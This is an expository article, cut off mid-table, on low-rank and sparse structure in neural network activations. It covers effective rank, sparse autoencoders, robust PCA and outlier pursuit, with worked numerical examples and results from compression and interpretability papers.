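# Low-rank and sparse structure in neural network activations and its use in interpretability dictionaries

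## Activation matrices, rank, sparsity and dictionaries

Low-rank and sparse structure are two kinds of regularity that a large table of numbers can have. A table is low-rank when all its rows lie in a space of few dimensions. It is sparse, in the sense most relevant here, when each row can be rebuilt from a few building blocks chosen from a large set. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, look for both kinds of structure in the numbers a network computes as it processes text or images. They hope to break those numbers into parts that a person can name. Most of their recent tools assume only sparsity. It is much less settled whether the same numbers also contain a low-rank part, and how sparsity-based tools treat it.

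### From text to a matrix

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each index selects one row of an embedding table, so the four tokens become four vectors of *d* numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, *d* is 768.

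The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models, then revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms every position separately. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Both add their output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

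$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the formula leaves out a rescaling step.

The activation matrix *X* contains a model's activation vectors at one layer, stacked as rows. It has *T* rows, one for each token position, and *d* columns. The rows can come from one text or many. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, stacks a model's input embeddings in the same way. In a network that processes images, each row corresponds to a small square patch of the image.

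### Rank, singular values and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. A matrix with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two. Rank cannot exceed *T* or *d*, so GPT-2 Small's activation matrix for a 100-token prompt has rank at most 100.

For recorded activations the exact rank says very little, since the slightest noise pushes it to its maximum. The singular value decomposition (SVD) offers a graded version. It writes any matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of unit length, the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the rows extend along each direction, and *U* holds the relative position of each row. Take four tokens in two dimensions:

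$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3\\ 3 & 5\\ -5 & -3\\ -3 & -5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of *X* lie mostly along (1, 1), with a small component along (1, −1). The singular values for these directions are 11.3 and 2.8. Keeping only the first direction turns both (5, 3) and (3, 5) into (4, 4) and gives the rank-1 matrix closest to *X* in squared error.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation after subtracting the average row. The directions are then the principal components, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variance along them. In the example, the average row is already zero, the squares are 128 and 8, and the first component explains 94% of the variance. If (10, 10) is added to every row and the average is not subtracted, the first singular value rises from 11.3 to 30.5, even though the differences between tokens are unchanged. *Dimensional Collapse in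 Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) accordingly centres its activations by default.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, compress the list of singular values into one number. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares $p_i$, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The shares in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all non-zero singular values are equal. It belongs to a wider family of measures called effective dimensionality, which Del Giudice (2020) describes as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the data. Roy and Vetterli compare rank and effective rank using a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries depend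 on a correlation ρ. The rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 when ρ is 0 to about 3.1 at 0.5 and about 1.5 at 0.9.

Papers differ in how they compute effective rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how similar the outputs of different language models are, applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and for the four tokens above they give 1.25, while the original method gives 1.65. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses the singular values but averages them over many prompts and three training runs before applying the formula. Comparing effective ranks across papers is therefore risky, though comparing them within one paper is usually fine.

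Effective rank does not change when the axes are rotated, as Roy and Vetterli show, but sparsity depends entirely on the axes.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding represents each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary, a set of *m* directions that form the rows of a matrix *D*. The list of coefficients is the vector's sparse code. Suppose the dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) needs two coefficients with the first two entries, but only one with the third, since it equals 5 times (0.6, 0.8). This dictionary is overcomplete because it has three entries in two dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary allows many codes for the same vector, so it makes sense to prefer the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients.

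Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than its activation space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. PCA returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*), so researchers who want one direction per feature use overcomplete dictionaries. The smallest example in that survey stores two on-off features in the single number $f_1 - f_2$, which is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. This fails only when both are on at once, which seldom happens if each feature is rare. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues caution that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

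Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector, which is too slow for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-layer network that learns to predict the code instead. It takes the vector *x* of one token and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zD + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first map is the encoder, and its function σ sets most coefficients to zero and allows no negative ones. The second map, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the dictionary. Each entry of *z*, together with its encoder and decoder directions, is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offsets to minimise

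$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where *S* penalises codes with many active latents and λ sets the price.

The first SAEs for language models penalized the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients, because the more natural penalty, the number of active latents, provides no gradient to train on. The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients that should stay as well as those that should vanish. If a token's true coefficient on some isolated direction is *a* and the learned coefficient is *z*, then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The L1 penalty also forces designers to fix the length of the dictionary directions. Otherwise, training could halve every coefficient and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

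TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep the *k* largest coefficients of each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the *n* × *k* largest coefficients across a batch of *n* tokens, so a single token can keep more or fewer than *k*. The table applies each rule to two invented tokens with four latents. The L1 row assumes that the dictionary directions are perpendicular.

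| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 5, 4, 3, 0.1 | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a large coefficient from token A and keeps a near-zero one for token B. BatchTopK avoids both errors by letting the number of active latents vary between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with the beginning-of-sequence token among those with the fewest. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. Both rules need an auxiliary loss to counter dead latents, which never activate. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a very large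 dictionary can end up dead.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Some authors call activations sparse when most entries of *X* itself are zero or close to it. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) covers this kind of sparsity. Older networks produced many exact zeros because their activation function set all negative values to zero. Current language models use smoother functions and produce none. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore keep the largest entries of a vector until these account for a fraction *p* of its total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. With *p* = 0.8, the vector (5, 3, 1, 1) becomes (5, 3, 0, 0). They then look for the highest share of entries that can be set to zero while the model retains 99% of its accuracy.

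An SAE approximates the activation matrix *X* as *ZD*, where each row of *Z* is the code for one token. The codes are sparse, so each row of *Z* has few non-zero entries, although the rows of *X* may have no zeros at all.

Neither kind of sparsity implies low rank. Consider four tokens in four dimensions, each of which uses exactly one dictionary entry:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{Z}\;
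\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{D} = X.$$

These codes are as short as any code for a non-zero vector can be. Yet *X* equals *D*, which has rank 4 and contains no zeros. Its singular values are all 2, so its effective rank is also 4, the highest possible. In *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization*, Rambhatla, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that in image data, too, sparse codes keep each data point in a small subspace while the dataset as a whole may span the full space. Conversely, a matrix made of four copies of the row (1, 1, 1, 1) has rank 1 and no zeros.

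Measurements on real models show that rank and sparsity are different quantities. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the gate vector in MLP layers, which scales the layer's hidden units, with the intermediate vector that results from the scaling. The two had similar effective ranks, but for most model sizes, the model tolerated far fewer deleted entries in the gate vector.

### The model with both parts

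If activations have structure of both kinds, the natural description is a sum:

$$X = L + ZD + E.$$

*L* is a matrix of low rank *r*, *Z* holds the sparse codes, *D* is the dictionary, and *E* is the residual. Signal processing researchers developed this equation in stages. *Learning efficient sparse and low rank models* (2012) writes PCA as *X* = *L* + *E* and robust PCA as *X* = *L* + *O* + *E*, where *O* has a few non-zero entries of any size. *Semi-blind Source Separation via Sparse Representations and Online Dictionary Learning* (2012) describes an extension in which the added component is not itself sparse but has a sparse code in a known dictionary. Rambhatla and colleagues analyse that version and list its special cases: PCA when the dictionary is zero, ordinary sparse recovery when *L* is absent, and robust PCA when *D* is the identity matrix, which is the setting of principal component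 pursuit and its recovery theorem. *Decentralized Dictionary Learning Over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2018) includes a low-rank part in a problem where the dictionary is also unknown, as it is inside a neural network.

A standard SAE is the case *L* = 0, apart from its constant offset. If the activations contain a low-rank part, the dictionary has to represent it. Each direction along which every token varies then takes up a dense latent, meaning one that is active almost everywhere, or a pair of latents if the variation takes both signs. With *r* such directions, roughly *r* of the *k* latents available to each token are used for the low-rank part, and only the rest are left for the sparse part. The equation alone does not determine which description is right, since one can always move a direction out of *L* and into *D*. Only the limits on the rank of *L* and on the number of active latents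 separate the two parts, and even with those limits a researcher has three choices to make.

The rank of an activation matrix depends on which tokens are pooled. Suppose each of 1,000 documents has its own topic direction, along which all its tokens shift by varying amounts. The shifts within any one document form a rank-1 matrix, but the shifts across all the documents may span the whole of a 768-dimensional space. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* shows that the covariance of pooled groups is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between their means, and that pooling can add directions that neither term contains alone. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* decomposes one prompt of 32,000 tokens at a time. SAE training pools far more widely. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of web text in batches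 of 4,096, and *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that their objective amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent draws from one distribution, which leaves out any structure that belongs to a document or to the order of its tokens.

The sparse part also needs a basis. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the network's own coordinates are a sensible candidate because the activation function acts on each one separately. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating it leaves the computation intact but destroys any zeros in *X*. Researchers therefore learn *D* from data, but two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization often share fewer than half of their features. A poor sparse fit may reflect the dictionary rather than the activations.

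*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge a reconstruction $\hat{X}$. One compares it directly with the original activations *X*, for instance by the share of variance it explains. The other substitutes $\hat{X}$ for *X* in the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This second score depends on the baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with all activations at that site set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 90% of the loss added by zeroing. If setting the activations to their average gives a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction recovers only 75% of the loss added by averaging.

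Methods can also rank differently on reconstruction error and on damage to predictions. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at every sparsity level they tried, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the lowest, *k* = 16. Shi and colleagues review a starker case from Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, even though replacing the activations along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output after the first token. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained partly on the model's output used two latents for the same neighbourhood.

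Directions that hold little of the variance can still strongly affect a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues chose directions by their effect on the words a model is about to produce. These directions held only 6 to 7% of the variance of the concept vectors they tested. Swapping that small component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for swapping the rest of the vectors. The result comes from a single self-published report on proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues, who review it, found no replication.

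## Splitting a matrix into low-rank and sparse parts with robust PCA

Robust PCA is a method for splitting a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part without knowing either in advance. Much of its appeal comes from a demonstration on surveillance video. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, took 200 greyscale frames of an airport, each with 176 × 144 pixels. Written as a row, one frame is a list of 25,344 brightness values, so the video is a matrix with 200 rows and 25,344 columns. (They stack the frames as columns, but the answer is the same either way.)

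If the airport were empty, the rows would be nearly identical and the matrix would be close to rank 1. People walking through change only a small share of the pixels in each frame, but they change them a lot. Ordinary PCA works badly on such data because it minimises squared error, which lets a single grossly wrong entry pull its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

In one video, robust PCA put the static background into the low-rank part *L* and the moving pedestrians into the sparse part *S*. It also put one person into *L* because they stood still throughout the clip. This is correct by the method's definition, though a longer recording might have moved that person into *S*. The background depends on which frames are included, just as the rank of an activation matrix depends on which tokens are included. The background also need not be a single fixed image. In a second video, 250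 frames of a lobby where the lighting changed drastically, *L* held the main lighting conditions.

### Principal component pursuit and its recovery theorem

The method behind these results is principal component pursuit (PCP), which solves

$$\min_{L,S}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M.$$

Here $\|L\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of *L*, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *S*. These norms replace the rank of *L* and the number of non-zero entries in *S*, which are computationally intractable to minimise. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a survey, explains that the L1 norm stands in for the number of non-zero entries. The nuclear norm is the L1 norm of the list of singular values, so it stands in for the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank of *L*. The resulting problem is convex,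 so any local minimum is also a global one.

For a matrix with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns, Candès and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{\max(n_1, n_2)}$, which is about 0.0063 for the airport video. The value depends only on the shape of the matrix, so it needs no tuning.

PCP cannot always find the right split, because the data do not always determine one. A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both sparse and of rank 1, and nothing in it indicates which part it belongs to. This is a problem of identifiability. To exclude such cases, Candès and colleagues require the low-rank part to be incoherent, which roughly means that its singular vectors are not themselves sparse. If the true low-rank part has rank *r* and decomposition $L_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$, it is incoherent with parameter μ when

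$$\max_i \|U^\top e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n_1}, \qquad \max_j \|V^\top e_j\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n_2}, \qquad \max_{i,j} |(UV^\top)_{ij}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{n_1 n_2}}.$$

The vector $e_i$ selects one row of *U* or *V*. In the video, *U* has one row per frame and *V* has one row per pixel. The first two conditions hold with μ = 1 when all frames contribute equally to the low-rank directions and all pixels do too. If a single frame accounts for one direction by itself, μ must be at least $n_1/r$.

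The theorem then makes one assumption about the sparse part, that its non-zero entries sit at uniformly random positions. Their sizes and signs can be anything. Write *n* for the larger dimension and *n′* for the smaller. PCP returns exactly the true $L_0$ and $S_0$, with probability at least $1 - cn^{-10}$, provided that

$$\text{rank}(L_0) \le \frac{\rho_r\, n'}{\mu (\log n)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad S_0 \text{ has at most } \rho_s n_1 n_2 \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

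The theorem establishes only that suitable positive constants *c*, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ exist. The guarantee is still strong because it allows a fixed fraction of the entries to be corrupt, no matter how large the matrix is. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed the same convex program in parallel. Their recovery condition doesn't assume any randomness, but it guarantees recovery only when the corrupt fraction shrinks as the matrix grows, even if the rank stays constant.

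The theorem does not cover the airport video, because the pixels of a pedestrian form a connected patch rather than a random scatter. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not apply, but they find empirically that PCP works on the video anyway. The theorem probably does not cover activations either, since the positions of their large entries are unlikely to be random. Whether PCP works on activations is therefore also an empirical question.

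### One pass of the algorithm

Take a "video" of four frames with four pixels each. The background has brightness 2 everywhere, and in the first frame a person raises the first pixel to 10:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 12 and 4. The closest rank-1 matrix has (9, 3, 3, 3) as its first row and (3, 1, 1, 1) as each of the other three. A truncated SVD therefore assigns most of the person to the background and gets the brightness of every other pixel wrong.

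For PCP, λ is 1/2. Leaving everything in *L* gives an objective value of 12 + 4 = 16, and moving everything to *S* gives 40/2 = 20. The intended split, a background with nuclear norm 8 and a single sparse entry of 8, gives the minimum, 8 + 8/2 = 12.

The alternating algorithm reaches it by updating *L* and *S* in turn. A third matrix, *Y*, accumulates the part of *M* that the two have so far failed to explain. With a penalty parameter ρ, each pass does the following:

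1. Compute the SVD of $M - S + Y/\rho$, subtract 1/ρ from every singular value, set any negative results to zero, and call the rebuilt matrix *L*.
2. Shrink every entry of $M - L + Y/\rho$ towards zero by λ/ρ, set entries smaller than that to zero, and call the result *S*.
3. Add $\rho(M - L - S)$ to *Y*.

Candès and colleagues choose ρ as the number of entries divided by four times their absolute sum, here 16/160 = 0.1. The threshold for singular values is then 10 and the threshold for entries is 5. *S* and *Y* start at zero. In the first pass, the singular values 12 and 4 become 2 and 0, which gives

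$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.17&0.17&0.17\\0.5&0.17&0.17&0.17\\0.5&0.17&0.17&0.17 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M - L = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5&1.5&1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.83&1.83&1.83\\1.5&1.83&1.83&1.83\\1.5&1.83&1.83&1.83 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the top-left entry of the remainder exceeds 5, so *S* gets 3.5 there and zero everywhere else. The person is already in the right place but far too faint, and *L* is too dark. The next two passes raise the sparse entry to 6.2 and then 7.7, toward 8. They also raise the entries of *L* outside the first row and column to 1.3 and then 1.7, toward 2. The airport video took 806 passes and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Most of the computation in each pass is the SVD.

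### Outliers that fill a row or a column

If the person instead fills the whole first frame, its row becomes (10, 10, 10, 10). The intended split then has an objective value of 8 + 16 = 24. But the new matrix has rank 1, and putting all of it in *L* gives only 21.2. PCP therefore returns *S* = 0 and fails to separate the person from the background. The same happens when a single pixel is stuck at 10 in every frame, which fills a column.

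Both patterns are common in transformers. Such rows are outlier tokens, whose activation vectors have far larger norms than those of other tokens, and such columns are outlier dimensions, coordinates that are large on nearly every token. A matrix that is zero outside a few rows or columns has low rank however large its entries are, so PCP's objective does not clearly favor putting it in *S*.

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, changed the penalty to deal with whole outlying data points. In the layout used here, with data points as rows, their method replaces the L1 norm of *S* with the sum of the lengths of its rows, so that a row is either an outlier as a whole or not at all. It recovers the subspace of the ordinary points and identifies the outliers. It does not recover what an outlier would have been without the corruption, since nothing of that survives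 in the data. The guarantee holds when the share γ of outliers satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu r}.$$

For a subspace of rank 10 with μ = 1, this allows about 0.7% of tokens to be outliers. Without further assumptions, no method can succeed once the share reaches 1/(*r* + 1), or 9% here. The guarantee also covers only outliers that lie outside the shared subspace. The row (10, 10, 10, 10) lies within it, because it is a scaled-up version of the background, but Outlier Pursuit would still flag it. With λ = 3/7, the value Xu and colleagues set for a single outlier, moving the excess (8, 8, 8, 8) into *S* lowers the objective from 21.2 to 14.9.

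Xu and colleagues point out that rotating all the data points together changes the performance of PCP but not that of Outlier Pursuit. For example, a rotation can turn the sparse row (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is not sparse. This matters for activations because the residual stream has no preferred axes, so whether PCP finds a sparse part there may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

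Szolnoky (2026), in *D-SLR*, applied the whole-row idea to the embedding tables of two small language models, whose rows are the vectors that enter the residual stream. D-SLR stores some rows exactly and approximates the others with a shared low-rank basis. No row is split between the two, and Szolnoky proves that this restriction never increases the squared error. With half of the table's parameters, D-SLR changed about a tenth as many of Gemma 3 270M's predictions as a truncated SVD of the same size. However, Szolnoky weighted the table by statistics from a text corpus, which tends to make the rows of frequent tokens heavy, and storing the heaviest rows did almost as well. Much of the gain may therefore come from storing common tokens exactly, which makes the result weaker evidence of outlying directions than it may seem.

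### A sparse part seen through a dictionary

PCP looks for a part of the matrix that is sparse entry by entry, whereas an SAE needs only sparse codes. The classical problem closest to an SAE with a low-rank part is the one that Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, studied for internet backbone traffic. There, normal traffic is low-rank and anomalies affect only a few flows at a time. In the notation used for activations, their program is

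$$\min_{L,Z}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda\|Z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = L + ZD,$$

with a known dictionary *D* that may have more entries than the space has dimensions.

Mardani and colleagues prove that the program recovers both parts exactly when the rank is small enough, the non-zero coefficients are few and well spread out, and small groups of dictionary directions are close to perpendicular. The three-entry dictionary from the previous section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how recovery can fail. Its entries are redundant, since 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second minus the third is zero. Adding these coefficients to any token's code therefore leaves the activation unchanged. Sparsity usually rules out the code with more non-zero coefficients, but only if codes use few entries compared with the smallest redundant group in the dictionary.

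The other obstacle is overlap between the dictionary and the low-rank subspace. Mardani and colleagues measure it by the largest cosine between any dictionary direction and that subspace. If *L* runs along (0.6, 0.8), the three dictionary entries have cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The third entry therefore lies inside the subspace, so on any given token one can move some of *L* into the code and back. Recovery is also doubtful if the low-rank part is concentrated on a few tokens, or if a few dictionary entries are enough to build it.

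In such cases, λ in effect sets the number of tokens on which a direction has to appear before it counts as low-rank. Suppose one dictionary direction of unit length appears on *m* tokens, always with the coefficient *a*, and overlaps with nothing else. It adds $a\sqrt{m}$ to the objective as part of *L* and $\lambda a m$ as part of the code, so the objective is lower with the direction in *L* when $m > 1/\lambda^2$. A latent is usually called dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To match that threshold on a million tokens, one would set λ to about 0.003.

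Inside a neural network the dictionary is unknown and has to be learned. The product *ZD* then multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex and different training runs can end in different solutions. As in any SAE with an L1 penalty, one also has to fix the lengths of the directions. Most importantly, the recovery conditions apply to *D*, which is now learned. If the allowed rank of *L* is too small, adding dictionary entries inside the low-rank subspace reduces the reconstruction error, but the theorem's conditions exclude this overlap. The result of Mardani and colleagues therefore gives no guarantee for an SAE trained jointly with a low-rank part. It does suggest checking the cosines between the learned directions and the low-rank subspace after training.

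### Weights and attention

Researchers have applied robust PCA to transformers mostly to make them smaller or more robust, and mostly to their weights. Ma, Bal and colleagues (2026) ran the most literal test in *SALAAD*, applying robust PCA to the attention and MLP weight matrices of two trained Llama models and measuring how much structure it found. They measured the rank of *L* as the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99.9% of the sum of all its singular values, divided by the maximum possible rank. This differs from the entropy-based effective rank.

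| Model | Share of maximum rank in *L* | Share of zeros in *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary training | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary training | 54.6% | 81.6% |
| 1B model trained to be low-rank plus sparse, true values | 23.1% | 94.2% |
| The same model, values recovered by robust PCA | 25.3% | 97.4% |

A part that needs half of all possible directions is hardly low-rank. The last two rows are a control. Ma and colleagues trained a model to have a low-rank part and a sparse part, added the two together, and found that robust PCA approximately recovered them. The weak result for ordinary models is therefore probably due to their weights rather than a failure of the method.

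*OATS* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) compresses a model by replacing every weight matrix with two cheaper pieces, one sparse and one low-rank, that add up to roughly the original. It alternates between a truncated SVD and keeping only the largest entries of the remainder. Removing half of the parameters of Llama-3 8B this way lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65.0% to 56.5%. The best competing method, SparseGPT, which prunes weights without adding a low-rank term, reached 53.6%. Adding a low-rank term therefore improves on sparsity alone, but the loss of 8.5 points shows that the weights are not close to a sum of this kind with half the parameters, which is reasonably consistent with the previous paper.

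OATS's treatment of outlier dimensions is more relevant to activations. Before splitting a weight matrix, OATS multiplies each column by the overall size of the corresponding input coordinate, so that errors in the weights for large coordinates count for more. On the small model Phi-3 Mini at 40% compression, this scaling reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.3 to 11.5. Zhang and Papyan had to account for outlier dimensions in the activations even to split the weights well.

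We can learn little about the rank of activations from results on weights. If a layer's inputs lie in a few directions, its outputs do too, even if the weight matrix has full rank.

*Scatterbrain* (2021) treats the matrix of attention weights between tokens as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, and notes that a common iterative method for finding the split is too slow to repeat at every training step. In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) instead work with a matrix of activations, the key vectors. Each attention head computes a key for every token and compares it with other tokens' queries to determine how much information those tokens take from it. Their method, RPC-Attention, runs a few passes of the PCP algorithm on the matrix of keys. They replace the thresholding of singular values with the attention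 operation itself, arguing that attention outputs tend to have low rank. The modified algorithm no longer solves the PCP problem, so the recovery theorem does not apply to it.

With six passes in the first layer, a small vision transformer improved from 70.4% to 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. Under a common type of adversarial attack, its accuracy rose from 23.4% to 27.2%. Teo and Nguyen also trained a language model with four passes in each of its first four layers. Its test perplexity fell from 36.4 to 35.3 on clean text and from 44.3 to 43.2 on text with maliciously swapped words. If the method worked by removing sparse corruption, the gain should be clearly larger on the corrupted text, but the two gains are almost equal. The image results fit that explanation better because the gain was larger under attack. Neither result shows that the keys are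 a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one, since the extra computation could improve performance for other reasons.

### Key-value caches

A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache consists of activation matrices with one row per token, so it becomes very large for long texts. *GEAR* (2024) compresses it with all three terms of the classical model. It stores outlier entries in a sparse matrix, rounds the remaining entries to a few bits, and adds a low-rank matrix to correct the rounding error. Because the low-rank matrix describes the compression error rather than the cache itself, GEAR is weaker evidence for low-rank structure in activations than its three-part form suggests.

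More recent methods apply a low-rank approximation directly to the cache and make exceptions for whole tokens. *iS-KV* (2026) stores recent tokens and a set of protected tokens exactly, and approximates the others with a truncated SVD that it updates as the text grows. *LowRAM* (2026) stores low-rank keys, predicts the values from them, and keeps a correction only for tokens whose values are hard to predict this way. ShadowKV, as described in *S⁴R* (2026), also stores low-rank keys. Its "sparse" reconstruction means rebuilding only selected tokens when they are needed, not adding back a sparse remainder.

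These designs resemble Outlier Pursuit more than PCP. This could be because the departures from low rank in a cache belong to particular tokens rather than to scattered entries, but it could equally be because scattered entries take more space to store. Each one needs its row and column recorded along with its value, and GEAR describes this overhead as considerable. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of language model compression, covers further methods that split weights, rather than caches, into sparse and low-rank parts.

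No one appears to have published a direct robust PCA of residual-stream activations. The experiment would take little compute on a small model, but plain PCP would be a poor choice because it depends on the axes and handles outlier tokens and dimensions badly. Results from Outlier Pursuit, or from a version of robust PCA with a dictionary, would be easier to interpret.

### An SVD of SAE activations

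*Activation Pattern SVD*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes interpreting SAE latents by looking for low-rank structure in the codes instead of the activations. Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. The post objects that the right pattern can be hard to guess from these texts and that extreme examples may not be typical. It proposes a matrix *A* with one row per text and one column per latent, where each entry is the latent's activation on the last token of the text. An SVD of *A* would express each latent's pattern of activity as a combination of a small number of "prototypes", so a person would only have to interpret the prototypes. The post describes the idea as a thought experiment and reports no results.

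A commenter asked why *A* should have low rank when it is very sparse, since the two properties are often in tension, and expected the singular vectors to be dense and hard to interpret. Sparsity does put a lower bound on the rank. Suppose each row of *A* has at most *k* non-zero entries and each of its *m* columns has at least one. If *A* has rank *r*, then every row is a linear combination of a fixed set of *r* rows. Those *r* rows have non-zero entries in at most *rk* columns, so every row of *A* is zero outside those columns. Since every column has a non-zero entry, *rk* must be at least *m*, and the rank is at least *m*/*k*. With 16,000 latents in use and 50 active per token, *A* has a rank of at least 320.

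The commenter's objection is therefore right about very small ranks, but 320 is still only 2% of 16,000. A matrix reaches this minimum when its latents fall into fixed groups of 50 that always fire together in the same proportions. When latents fire independently, the rank is far higher. An approximate decomposition could still be useful at a rank below this minimum, but dense latents would probably dominate its leading prototypes because their columns have so many non-zero entries. Whether the proposal can work depends on how strongly latents fire in groups, which the spectrum of *A* for an existing SAE would show.

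## The reduced rank of attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B

An attention layer adds its output to the residual stream, so both have the same number of dimensions, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (later retitled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*), Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of these dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream use about 90%. They argue that this difference helps explain why SAEs for attention outputs have so many dead latents.

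### Three measurements

Wang and colleagues ran SlimPajama, a large English text collection, through the model and recorded 10 million activation vectors of each type in a middle layer. They removed a few vectors with extreme norms where these distorted the result, then subtracted the average vector and computed the SVD.

| Measure | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
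| Directions that hold 99% of the variance | about 60% | above 90% | above 90% |
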